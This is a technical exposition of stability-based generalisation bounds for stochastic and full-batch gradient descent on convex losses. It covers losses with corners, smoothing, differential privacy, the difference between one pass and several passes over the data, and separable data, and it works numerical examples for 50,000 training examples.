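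E δ_T ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n.

Multiplying this bound by L gives a bound on uniform stability. If the step size varies, √(Σ η_t²) replaces η√T and Σ η_t replaces ηT. The argument also holds when SGD projects onto a convex set after each step.

In Shin and Park's counterexample, the rounded updates keep pushing two runs apart along the line that joins them. Exact subgradients of a convex loss cannot do this, even at corners, because they are monotone.

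The proof assumes the worst case at every step where both runs use the same example. With the hinge loss, two runs on the same side of that example's corner receive the same subgradient, so the distance between them does not change. If the corner lies between the runs in only one in a hundred of these steps, the √T term is ten times smaller.

### Full batches, random sampling and fixed orders

Bassily and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for three procedures. The table gives the bounds for L = 1. The fixed-order procedure uses the same permutation of the examples in every pass, and its average case assumes that the permutation was drawn at random before training.

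| Procedure | Bound on the average distance | Bound for individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch descent | 4η√T + 4ηT/n | the same (nothing is random) |
| SGD with replacement | 4 min(1, T/n) η√T + 4ηT/n | 4η√T + 4ηT/n, with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/2) |
| SGD in a fixed order | 2 min(1, T/n) η√T + 4ηT/n | 2η√T + 4ηT/n, for every order |

The factor min(1, T/n) helps only in runs shorter than one pass. Two SGD runs stay identical until the replaced example comes up, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. Full-batch descent uses every example at every step, so its runs differ from the first step and it gains nothing from stopping early.

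In the first pass, the leading term for SGD is therefore of order ηT^(3/2)/n, compared with ηT/n for a smooth loss.

### A problem that attains the bound

For each of the three procedures, Bassily and colleagues also found a problem on which the average distance is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor. The parameters lie in a ball of radius 1 and both runs start at its centre, the origin. The shared examples all have the loss

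max(0, w_1 − ν, …, w_D − ν),

where ν is a tiny positive number. At the origin the largest entry in the list is 0, so the gradient is zero. In one dataset the remaining example is another copy of the same thing, and the run on that dataset never moves.

In the other dataset that example has the loss −c(w_1 + … + w_D), with c very small. A step on it raises every coordinate by ηc, which is slightly more than ν, so the run moves past the corner. All D coordinates now tie for the largest entry, and the algorithm may use the subgradient for any one of them. If it picks the first, the next step lowers w_1 by η. The other coordinates still tie, so the following steps lower w_2, w_3 and so on. Apart from the small drift, each of these steps is perpendicular to the run's current position, and after m of them the run is η√m from the origin, where the other run remains.

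The process needs a fresh coordinate for every step. It ends when training ends, or after 1/η² steps, when the run reaches the edge of the ball. The lower bound therefore requires

d ≥ min(T, 1/η²),

where d is the number of parameters. For one pass over 50,000 examples at η = 1/√n, that means 50,000 parameters. With only 1,000, the same construction separates the runs by about 0.14 instead of 1. Averaging the parameter vectors of the run does not help either. Each coordinate that moves in the first half of training stays displaced for at least half the run, so the average is still at a distance of order η√T.

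The construction depends on starting exactly at the origin and on an unlucky choice among tied subgradients. A random starting point would miss the tiny region around the corner, and Bassily and colleagues leave open whether any lower bound holds with random initialisation. The separated parameters also have almost the same loss on both kinds of example. The separation still counts in full towards uniform stability, which takes the worst case over all test points, including one with a linear loss that rises along the line between the runs. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that in other constructions a term of order η√T can appear in the test error itself from the end of the second pass.

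### The cost with 50,000 examples

Adding the optimisation error bounds the excess risk. For L = 1, a parameter set of radius 1 and a start at its centre, the excess risk of the averaged parameters is at most

2η√T + 4ηT/n + 1/(2ηT) + η/2.

The usual step size for a single pass is η = 1/√n, which makes η√T equal to 1 and the stability part alone equal to 2.02. Two models in this set can differ in loss by at most 2, so the bound is vacuous. For a smooth loss, the same run has a stability bound of 0.009.

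Smaller steps and longer training make the bound informative. With η = n^(−3/2) and T = n², the first three terms are all of order 1/√n and the fourth is negligible. For 50,000 examples the total is 0.029, but training takes 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes over the data. Full-batch gradient descent needs the same number of steps, and each step requires 50,000 gradients.

No other constant step size reaches order 1/√n much sooner. Good optimisation requires ηT to be at least of order √n, and stability requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T at least of order n. The same lower bound on T holds for varying step sizes, because Σ η_t is at most √T times √(Σ η_t²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

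A looser guarantee is much cheaper. Apart from the first row, this table uses the step size that minimises the bound:

| Passes | Steps | Step size | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.0045 (1/√n) | 2.0 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.00015 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 0.000026 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.027 |
| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |

The classical single-pass bound of 0.0045 also holds for losses with corners. Stability is useful when SGD reuses examples and the training error can be measured. After K passes, the expected generalisation gap is at most 2η√(Kn) + 4ηK. To keep this bound below 0.1 over ten passes, the step size must not exceed 0.00007, whereas a smooth loss would allow 0.005.

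### Between a corner and a smooth curve

Some losses bend sharply without having a true corner. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, covered the whole range with one condition, known as Hölder continuity of the gradient:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖^α, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 this is β-smoothness. At α = 0 the gradient may jump, but by no more than β. The hinge loss raised to a power q between 1 and 2 has α = q − 1, as does the regression loss |y − ⟨w, x⟩|^q.

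The one-parameter picture explains how α enters. Two runs at distance δ have gradients that differ by at most βδ^α, so a shared step changes the distance by at most ηβδ^α. It can separate the runs only if they jump past each other, which requires ηβδ^α to exceed δ. That happens only at distances below (ηβ)^(1/(1−α)). In several dimensions the same scale appears: a shared step adds at most a constant times η^(2/(1−α)) to the squared distance. After T steps, the price of the bend is of order

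√T · η^(1/(1−α)),

which takes the place of η√T. For one pass at η = 1/√n, it equals n^(−α/(2(1−α))). With 50,000 examples that is 1 for a true corner, 0.16 for α = 1/4 and 0.0045 for α = 1/2.

The exponent α = 1/2 is the threshold. From there on, the extra term is no larger than 1/√n, and about n steps suffice for an excess risk of order 1/√n, just as for smooth losses. Below it, Lei and Ying need a number of steps of order n^((2−α)/(1+α)):

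| Loss | α | Order of T | For n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hinge | 0 | n² | 2.5 billion |
| hinge to the power 1.25 | 1/4 | n^1.4 | 3.8 million |
| hinge to the power 1.5 | 1/2 | n | 50,000 |
| squared hinge | 1 | n | 50,000 |

The last column ignores constant factors. Lei and Ying use on-average model stability and do not require a Lipschitz constant. In *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses* (2021), Wang, Lei and colleagues obtained the same extra term for the worst pair of datasets, with high probability over SGD's random choices.

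### Rounding off the corner

For a linear model, a slight change to the hinge loss avoids the n² steps. A piece of a parabola replaces the corner for margins from 1 − h to 1, and the straight part is lowered by h/2 so that the pieces join. The new loss is never above the hinge loss and at most h/2 below it. If the inputs have length at most 1, the new loss is smooth with β = 1/h, and gradient updates with any step size up to 2h are non-expansive.

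With η = 1/√(3n) and h = η/2, the theory for smooth losses bounds the excess risk after one pass by 0.0077. Returning to the original hinge loss adds at most 0.0006. The resulting bound is better than the table's best entry and takes 50,000 steps instead of 2.5 billion. The extra steps are therefore due to using plain subgradient steps, and a learner who knows the shape of the corner can avoid them.

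Smoothing is harder for a general convex loss, because computing the gradient of the smoothed loss requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, note that an earlier algorithm of this kind needed on the order of n^4.5 gradient computations for n examples, or about 10²¹ when n is 50,000. They call the search for a faster uniformly stable method an interesting problem in itself. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, input), have corners too, but their losses are not convex and monotonicity fails.

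### Noise for differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. An algorithm has this property, with parameters ε and p, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every event E

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S') ∈ E) + p.

One way to achieve differential privacy is to train as usual and add Gaussian noise to the final parameters. The noise must hide the effect of replacing one example, which is what argument stability measures. If replacing one example never moves the parameters by more than ρ, noise with a standard deviation of ρ√(2 ln(1.25/p))/ε in each coordinate is enough. A bound on the average distance is not enough, because privacy must also hold in unlucky runs. Wang and colleagues therefore used a high-probability bound and counted its chance of failure towards p. For 50,000 examples in a fixed order, with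 η = n^(−3/2) and n² steps, ρ is 0.027. With ε = 1 and p = 1/n², the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 per coordinate. With about 32 parameters or more, the noise vector is typically at least as long as the radius of the parameter set. Wang and colleagues therefore shorten the steps as the number of parameters grows.

Bassily and colleagues instead added noise to every gradient. They set the amount of noise from the length of a single gradient and used stability only to bound the generalisation gap. Both runs receive the same noise, so it cancels from the distance between them and the earlier bound still applies. With n² steps, their algorithm reaches the best possible order of excess risk under differential privacy, 1/√n + √(d ln(1/p))/(εn).

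Private training on losses with corners does not require n² steps. In *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps*, Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021) smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random shifts of the parameters and used larger batches. With as many parameters as examples, their method takes of order n^1.375 gradient computations, or about 2.9 million for n = 50,000. Some extra computation is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. In *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, Menart and Nikolov (2025) considered algorithms that receive gradient information only through privacy-preserving messages, such as noisy gradients. Once the number of parameters d exceeds about n^(4/3), such an algorithm needs of order n²/√d gradient computations for the best possible accuracy, up to logarithmic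 factors. With 50,000 examples and 1.8 million parameters, that is about 1.8 million gradients, or 37 passes. For smooth losses, private algorithms reach the same accuracy with a number of gradients proportional to n.

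## One pass over the data and several passes

For a loss with corners, one pass over 50,000 examples at η = 1/√n has a vacuous stability bound of 2.02, although the classical bound on its excess risk is 0.0045. SGD generalises in this case because each example is new to the model when SGD uses it, rather than because of stability. From the second pass on, the examples are no longer new, and the excess risk can be far larger.

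### The direct argument for a single pass

The classical argument, called online-to-batch conversion, bounds the population risk without using the training error. Let w* be the best model in the allowed set and D its distance from the starting point. After a step on example z_t,

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η⟨∇f(w_t; z_t), w_t − w*⟩ + η²L².

By convexity, the inner product is at least f(w_t; z_t) − f(w*; z_t). Summing over n steps cancels all the distances except the first and last, which leaves

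(1/n) Σ [f(w_t; z_t) − f(w*; z_t)] ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

This inequality holds for any sequence of examples, repeated or not. During the first pass, w_t depends only on earlier examples, so z_t is a test example for w_t, and E f(w_t; z_t) = E R(w_t). In expectation, the left-hand side is therefore the average excess risk of the parameter vectors along the run. Since R is convex, the excess risk of their average is no larger than this. Setting η = D/(L√n) gives an expected excess risk of at most DL/√n, which is the best possible order.

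The proof does not assume smoothness or compare neighbouring datasets. It fails in the second pass because w_t then already depends on z_t. The inequality still holds, but it bounds only the losses on examples SGD has already used.

### Good test error with a poor fit to the training data

Online-to-batch conversion uses the loss on each example just before SGD trains on it. The training error is measured on the same examples at the end of the run, when later steps may have undone the fit. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) proved in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this effect can be large, by finding a convex problem on which one pass at η = 1/√n has an excess risk of order 1/√n but a training error that exceeds the lowest possible training error by a constant.

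In this problem, each example z is a list of zeros and ones in which ones are rare. The main part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector w, counting only the coordinates where z has a one. Almost every model in the unit ball therefore has a population risk close to zero. A second part of the loss makes SGD move w by η at each step along a coordinate where every earlier example had a one. Later examples almost certainly have a zero there, so their gradients don't reverse the move.

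By the end of the pass, example j has a one in each of the n − j coordinates that SGD changed after using it. Its loss is about η√(n − j). At η = 1/√n, the average loss over the training set is about 2/3, even though the starting point w = 0 fits every example perfectly. The generalisation gap is therefore about −2/3, with the training error far above the test error.

Since the expected gap equals on-average stability, SGD is not stable on this problem even by the weakest of the four measures. But its test error is close to the best possible, so stability cannot be the general reason one-pass SGD works.

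Test error cannot exceed training error by much in this setting. Koren and colleagues showed that the lowest training error is, on average, at most 4LD/√n below the training error of w*, where D is now the diameter of the parameter set. Their proof uses the stability of a different algorithm, which minimises the training error plus a penalty. Together with the excess risk bound, this means test error can exceed training error by at most about 0.04 on average after one pass over 50,000 examples, for L = 1 and the unit ball. The result requires every individual loss to be convex. If only their average is convex, the test error of one-pass SGD can exceed its training error by an amount that does not shrink as n grows.

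Even with μ-strongly convex losses and the usual step sizes 1/(μt), the training error can exceed the test error by an amount of order 1/(μ√n), whereas the exact minimiser has a stability of order 1/(μn). Weight decay would guarantee a gap of order 1/√n only if μ were constant, which would pull the parameters too strongly towards zero.

### Smooth losses and very large steps

With step size η = 1/√n, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues applies to every loss with β up to 2√n and bounds the gap after one pass by order 1/√n. A large gap after one pass therefore requires a step size above 2/β or a loss with corners.

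In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) studied the second case in linear regression with squared error. Their simplest example has one training point and one step. Suppose each input has one informative coordinate with variance 100 and 1,000 irrelevant coordinates with variance 1, and the label is the informative coordinate divided by 10. The training point's informative coordinate is 10, so its label is 1, and its irrelevant coordinates have a squared length of 1,000.

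When the weights start at zero, the step size with the lowest test error is 1/110. It gives the informative coordinate a weight of 0.091, close to the correct 0.1, and the test error is 0.09, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. But on the training point, the contributions of the irrelevant coordinates add up in the same direction, and the model predicts 10 instead of 1, a squared error of 81. A step size of 1/1,100 would fit the training point exactly, but the test error would be 0.83.

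The better step is five times the limit 2/β for this example. It works only with fresh data, because reusing the same example would multiply its error by −9 at every step and training would diverge. Ranade and Sahai proved a similar result for one pass over many examples, using idealised training points whose irrelevant parts are exactly perpendicular. They report that the effect persists when training and test points come from the same Gaussian distribution.

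### Sampling with replacement

If SGD instead draws n examples with replacement, it fits both the training data and new data. Each draw is a uniform sample from the training set, so online-to-batch conversion applies with the training set as the population. The average of the parameter vectors then has training error within DL/√n of the minimum.

To bound the population risk, Koren and colleagues used the fact that after t − 1 draws, the next example is new with probability at least 1 − (t − 1)/n. They averaged the parameter vectors with weights proportional to this bound and proved that the excess risk is at most 10LD/√n. The generalisation gap is therefore also of order 1/√n, although the worst-case uniform stability at this step size is constant.

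Shuffling and sampling with replacement still differ in training error after several passes. When SGD makes K shuffled passes over n examples and the loss has corners, the training error can stay above the minimum by an amount of order n^(−1/4)K^(−3/4), whatever the step size. When SGD samples with replacement, the corresponding order is 1/√(nK). Ignoring constant factors, these amounts are 0.012 and 0.0014 for ten passes over 50,000 examples.

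### What a second pass can do

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni determined how bad the population risk can become when SGD makes several shuffled passes. For convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set, the worst-case excess risk from the end of the second pass onwards is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a constant maximum. The first term is optimisation error and the second comes from the corners. The matching upper bound combines the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues with a bound on the training error of shuffled SGD. It has a further term ηT/n, which is no larger than η√T for up to n passes.

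At η = 1/√n, the excess risk can therefore rise from order 1/√n after one pass to a constant after two. A smaller step size helps only partly. The best choice, of order T^(−3/4), gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.06 for two passes over 50,000 examples, compared with 0.0045 for one pass. The excess risk returns to order 1/√n only after about n passes.

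The first of the construction's two parts is a loss function, due to Vitaly Feldman, under which some models fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. It uses a collection of more than 2ⁿ vectors of zeros and ones, no two of which overlap too much. Each example is a random subset of these vectors that includes any given vector with probability one half. A model pointing along a vector u in the collection has a higher loss on examples that contain u and the minimum loss on all others.

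Each vector is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With more than 2ⁿ vectors, the chance that at least one is missing from all of them exceeds one half. Moving towards such a vector does not raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples. It plays the same role as the coordinate hidden in every training example in the problem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. That problem needed more than 2ⁿ parameters because it used coordinates. Here a multiple of n parameters is enough, because the number of vectors with limited overlap grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

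SGD started at zero would stay there under this loss alone, since zero is already a minimiser. The second part of the loss steers it away. In its simplest form it is

max(0, −w_1, …, −w_d).

All the entries tie at the origin, so SGD may stay still or raise any coordinate by η. It stays still during the first pass, then in the second pass raises the coordinates where the missing vector has a one. As in the construction of Bassily and colleagues, m such steps move the parameters a distance of η√m. A more elaborate version moves coordinates repeatedly and in blocks, which extends the process to about d³ steps.

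The gradient can point in this direction only if it depends on the whole training set, but the loss function is fixed before the data is drawn. Vansover-Hager and colleagues solved this with a method from Livni's *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024). Tiny changes to the parameters encode which examples SGD has used, and the gradient depends on this encoding. With this method, the result also no longer relies on an unlucky choice among tied subgradients.

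The same plan fails in the first pass because the record is incomplete. A vector missing from every subset so far is in about half of the subsets still to come, and those examples push the parameters back. The second pass has no new examples to correct the movement. More generally, if the plan worked in the first pass, it would contradict the bound from online-to-batch conversion.

A reversed version produces the large training error of one-pass SGD with about 1,424n log n parameters. Koren and colleagues needed a number exponential in n, and *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) needed order n². The reversed version uses a vector that is rare in the population but happens to be in all of the first n/16 examples and none of the later ones. SGD can then move towards this vector for the rest of the pass without correction.

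The lower bound for several passes uses 512n + 1 parameters, or about 26 million for 50,000 examples. Its constants are small, so for two passes at η = 1/√n it guarantees an excess risk of only about 0.003, for a loss with L = 4 on the unit ball. This figure does not shrink as n grows, but the theorem does not establish how much a second pass worsens results on ordinary data.

When SGD samples with replacement, the lower bound applies only after a multiple of n log n steps, because it takes about that many steps to draw every training example at least once. For 50,000 examples, n log n is about 541,000 steps, the equivalent of 11 passes. It is unknown exactly how fast overfitting develops within the second pass of shuffled SGD.

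It is also unclear how far the result extends to simpler models. For linear predictors of bounded length with the hinge loss, a class-wide bound limits the generalisation gap of every model to order 1/√n. With η = 1/√n, SGD with replacement also keeps training error within order 1/√n of the minimum, so its excess risk stays at that order over any number of passes. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether population risk can still deteriorate in such settings when the passes are shuffled.

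### Full-batch descent sees everything at its first step

Full-batch gradient descent has no phase of fresh examples, because its first gradient already depends on the whole training set. A steering term can therefore direct it towards a bad minimiser immediately. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) uses this to show that full-batch descent needs of order 1/ε⁴ steps to reach an excess risk of ε on every convex Lipschitz problem, while SGD needs of order 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 million steps against 10,000, and each full-batch step uses every example. Adding a penalty on large parameters leaves the order 1/ε⁴ unchanged. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021) extends the result to any method that accesses the data only through full-batch gradients.

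For this proof, Amir and colleagues had to make the unstable run end at a model that does badly on new data. Instability alone would not have been enough. In the example of Bassily and colleagues, replacing one training example moves the parameters a long way, but all the resulting models do well on new data.

For n steps at η = 1/√n, the worst cases are of the following orders:

| Procedure | Excess risk | Training error above its minimum |
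|---|---|---|
| SGD, one shuffled pass | 1/√n | constant |
| SGD with replacement | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Full-batch descent | constant | 1/√n |

Amir and colleagues' construction needed more than 2ⁿ parameters. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order n², and Livni to order n. With d parameters, Livni's lower bound on the excess risk of full-batch descent is of order

min(d/n, 1) · min(η√T, 1)

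for T up to about d³. At the common choice η = 1/√T, full-batch descent can thus need a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters, which makes it no better than the worst minimiser of the training error. One-pass SGD has no such requirement.

In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) constructed a problem with 6n parameters where every model within order n^(−3/2) of the lowest training error has a constant excess risk. One-pass SGD learns this problem only because it never fits the data that closely. For full-batch gradient descent run long enough that ηT exceeds √n, they derived a lower bound of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)), capped at a constant. The corresponding term in the upper bound is ηT/n. At ηT = n and n = 50,000, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 0.07 and the upper-bound term is 1, so the effect of very long training remains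 uncertain.

### What remains open for smooth losses

For losses with a fixed smoothness constant, the stability bound grows only in proportion to ηT/n, so a second pass cannot cause such a sudden rise. Whether the population risk can actually grow at this rate depends on the class of problems considered.

Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a lower bound of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent. It matches the upper bound, and its proof uses an example with only one parameter. A chance imbalance in the training set pushes that parameter in one direction by about η/√n per step, and neither the parameter nor the loss is bounded. Burla and Livni object that overfitting in this kind of example occurs only once the parameter reaches order √n. They argue that no method could be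 sure to learn with losses that large, so the example is weak evidence about gradient descent itself. Their own lower bound uses a bounded set but does not apply to smooth losses.

Recent work on smooth losses has mainly improved the upper bounds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the excess risk bound of order 1/√n to SGD with momentum over arbitrarily many passes, provided the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) replaces the worst-case constant L with a measure of how much gradient lengths vary across the data distribution. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses small step sizes at which several passes give a lower excess risk than one. None of these results settles whether a smooth convex loss on a bounded set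 can make the population risk of multi-pass SGD grow like ηT/n.

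## Data the model can fit almost exactly

Least-squares regression has a smooth, convex loss but no finite Lipschitz constant. For a prediction ⟨w, x⟩ and a target y, the loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² and its gradient is

(⟨w, x⟩ − y)x.

The gradient grows in proportion to the prediction error, so it has no upper limit when w can be any vector, and every bound that contains L is infinite. Confining w to a ball makes L finite, but L then depends on the largest error any model in the ball could make. With inputs of length 1, targets between −1 and 1 and a ball of radius 10, L is 11, so the factor L² multiplies the stability bound by 121. A run that fits the data well has gradients far smaller than 11 for most of its steps.

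Lei and Ying bounded the gradients in terms of the training loss at each step. If some model fits the data perfectly, their bound on the excess risk is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### A small loss has a small gradient

A nonnegative, β-smooth loss has a self-bounding property:

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2βf(w).

To prove it, start from the fact that smoothness keeps the loss below a parabola:

f(u) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), u − w⟩ + (β/2)‖u − w‖².

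The parabola on the right-hand side is lowest at u = w − ∇f(w)/β, where it equals f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β). This value is at least f(u), which is at least zero, so ‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2βf(w). A loss that was steep while close to zero would fall below zero before it could flatten out.

For least squares with β = ‖x‖², the two sides are equal. The proof does not use convexity.

### Replacing L with the training loss

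Let one run use the dataset S and the other its neighbour S^(i), which has z'_i in place of z_i. Steps on shared examples are again non-expansive for step sizes of at most 2/β. When the replaced example comes up, each run moves by η_t times its own gradient, so the self-bounding property gives

δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + η_t√(2β) · (√f(w_t; z_i) + √f(w'_t; z'_i)).

Both losses are training losses, because z_i belongs to the first run's dataset and z'_i to the second's, and by symmetry they have the same expectation. Averaging over i turns the individual losses into the training loss, because a mean of square roots is at most the square root of the mean. The replaced example comes up with probability 1/n per step, so the on-average model stability after T steps is at most

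(2√(2β)/n) Σ η_t E√R_S(w_t).

The earlier bound on the distance was (2L/n) Σ η_t. The new bound replaces L with √(2βR_S(w_t)), which shrinks as the model learns.

The averaging is essential because a low training loss limits only the average loss over the n examples, and a single example can have a loss up to n times as large. With 50,000 examples, a training loss of 0.001 still allows a loss of 50 on one mislabelled example. Uniform stability covers the case where that example is replaced, so the bound would again need a limit on the largest gradient. The replacement must also be random, because an arbitrary one could have an enormous target. The result therefore holds for typical datasets and can't replace a worst-case bound where one is needed, as in differential privacy.

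Suppose the training loss falls as 1/t over T = 50,000 steps. The square roots of the losses at each step sum to about 446, compared with 50,000 if the loss had stayed at 1, so the bound on the distance is about 1% as large. With β = 1, η = 1/2 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.013 if the loss falls and 1.4 if it stays at 1.

### From squared distance to the generalisation gap

Without L, the step from parameter distance to loss also needs a new argument. Let Δ be the difference A(S^(i)) − A(S). The expected generalisation gap is the average over i of

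E[f(A(S^(i)); z_i) − f(A(S); z_i)],

and the parabola above bounds this difference by ⟨∇f(A(S); z_i), Δ⟩ + (β/2)‖Δ‖². Now let ρ² be the mean of ‖Δ‖² over i, the datasets and the algorithm's random choices. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average inner product is at most ρ times the root-mean-square gradient, which the self-bounding property limits in turn. Hence

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] ≤ ρ√(2β E R_S(A(S))) + (β/2)ρ².

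Lei and Ying state the inequality with a free parameter, which is set to its best value here. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.014 when the training loss is 1 and at most 0.0002 when the training loss is 0.0001.

The inequality uses the mean squared distance, which can be much larger than the square of the mean distance. For instance, after a single step, two runs differ only if that step used the replaced example, which has probability 1/n. If the distance between them is then a, the mean squared distance is a²/n, while the square of the mean distance is a²/n².

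To follow the square through a step on the replaced example, the proof uses (a + b)² ≤ (1 + p)a² + (1 + 1/p)b², which holds for every p > 0. The factor 1 + p applies only with probability 1/n, so the expected growth per step is 1 + p/n. Setting p = n/T keeps the total growth over T steps below e, and the result is

ρ² ≤ (8eβ/n)(1 + T/n) Σ η_t² E R_S(w_t).

### Excess risk when a perfect model exists

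Suppose a model w* has zero loss on every example the distribution can produce, and let D be its distance from the starting point. With η = 1/(2β), the self-bounding property gives η²‖∇f‖² ≤ ηf, and convexity then gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − ηf(w_t; z),

where z is the example used at step t. Every step brings the run closer to w* by an amount that depends on the current loss. The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so the expected training losses along the whole run add up to at most D²/η = 2βD², however long the run is.

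After n steps with replacement, the average training loss is therefore at most 2βD²/n, and ρ² is at most 8eD²/n. The main term of the gap is a product of two square roots, each of order 1/√n, so it is of order 1/n. With constants included, the excess risk of the averaged parameters is at most about 22βD²/n. For β = D = 1 and 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.00044, about a tenth of 1/√n.

Hardt and colleagues' theorem cannot give this rate even when L is finite. When a perfect model exists, it gives a bound of order L²ηT/n + D²/(ηT), which is of order 1/√n at best. Chen and colleagues' trade-off between stability and speed relied on a lower bound of order 1/√n, which does not apply to problems with a perfect model. On these problems, a faster fall in training loss also improves the stability bound.

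If no model is perfect, only the average of the examples' gradients vanishes at the minimum, not each individual gradient. The replaced example keeps pushing the runs apart, and the sum of the training losses grows in proportion to T. In this case, Lei and Ying use steps of order 1/√n and obtain an excess risk of order (R(w*) + 1)/√n. A step size chosen with knowledge of R(w*) improves this to √(R(w*)/n), as *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* proves for SGD with or without momentum. With 50,000 examples and ignoring constants, this improved bound is 0.0045 for R(w*) = 1 and 0.00045 for R(w*) = 0.01. Once R(w*) is below 1/n, the bound is of order 1/n, or 0.00002.

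The training loss in the stability bound cannot be replaced with its excess over the minimum, which goes to zero on every problem. The same paper points out that this replacement would give a rate of 1/n for all smooth convex losses, contradicting the known lower bound of order 1/√n. For losses whose gradients are only Hölder continuous with exponent α, the bound is of order n^(−(1+α)/2) when a perfect model exists, which is no improvement for the hinge loss, where α = 0.

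The argument still works under the weaker condition that w* fits only the training examples, but D may then grow with n. Suppose the labels are random signs and the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The shortest vector that fits all n examples has a squared length of n, so the bound 22βD²/n equals 22, while the loss of the zero vector is only ½. The bound is therefore informative only if the data have a pattern that a fairly short parameter vector can express. This limitation also matters for interpolating neural networks, which fit every training example exactly.

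### Separable data and parameters that grow forever

In classification, two classes are linearly separable with margin γ if some unit vector u satisfies y⟨u, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example. Scaling u up brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite vector reaches zero. The parameters therefore grow without limit during training, and the distance D in the previous argument is infinite.

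Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, proved that the test loss nevertheless stays small. They compared the run with the vector u · ln(1/ε)/γ, which has a loss of at most ε on every example and whose length grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. With ε = 1/T, this limits the sum of the training losses over T steps to order ln²T/(ηγ²).

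They also used a stronger self-bounding property. If the inputs have length at most 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than the loss itself:

‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ f(w).

At a loss of 0.0001, the general property allows a gradient of length up to 0.007, while this one allows at most 0.0001. The gradient's length is at most a constant multiple of the loss f exactly when ln f is Lipschitz, which means that the loss falls no faster than exponentially.

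In their version of the stability argument, the second run skips every step that would have used example i. Only one gradient then separates the runs, and the average distance between them is at most

(η/n) Σ E R_S(w_t).

This holds for every training set, so only the average over i is still needed. The sum now contains the losses instead of their square roots. If the training loss at step t is 1/t, the sum of the losses is about 11 after 50,000 steps and 18 after 50 million, while the sum of their square roots would rise from 446 to about 14,000.

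The resulting bound on the test loss is of order

(ln²T/γ²)(1/T + 1/n).

For 50,000 examples, a margin γ of 0.5 and η = 1/2, the bound for the averaged parameters is about 0.02 after one pass and 0.03 after 1,000 passes. The corresponding bounds on the gap from the theorem of Hardt and colleagues are 0.5 and 500. The new bound is much weaker when the margin is small, reaching about 0.5 after one pass at γ = 0.1. It also requires the margin to hold for the whole distribution, so it does not cover training sets that are separable only by chance, which can happen particularly when there are more parameters than examples.

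Earlier explanations of why these models generalise relied on implicit bias, an algorithm's tendency to favour certain solutions without an explicit rule for doing so. As Schliserman and Koren recount, Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin on the training set. This convergence is so slow that guarantees based on it take effect only after a number of steps exponential in n. Shamir later analysed realistic training times and obtained a bound of the same order as the stability bound, but for the classification error rather than the loss. The distinction matters because the loss on new data can eventually rise while the classification error continues to fall. The stability bound limits any such rise to a logarithmic rate.

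The two explanations give different results for losses with heavier tails. Consider a loss that falls like m^(−a) as the margin m = y⟨w, x⟩ grows. The parameters must then become much longer to reach a given loss, and for a fixed γ the bound on the test loss is of order

T^(−a/(a+2)) + T^(2/(a+2))/n.

The bound is smallest at about one pass. For a = 2 and 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, it is 0.009 after one pass and 0.045 after 100. The first term cannot be improved in general, because Schliserman and Koren found a loss of this type on which gradient descent reduces the training error no faster than that term decreases.

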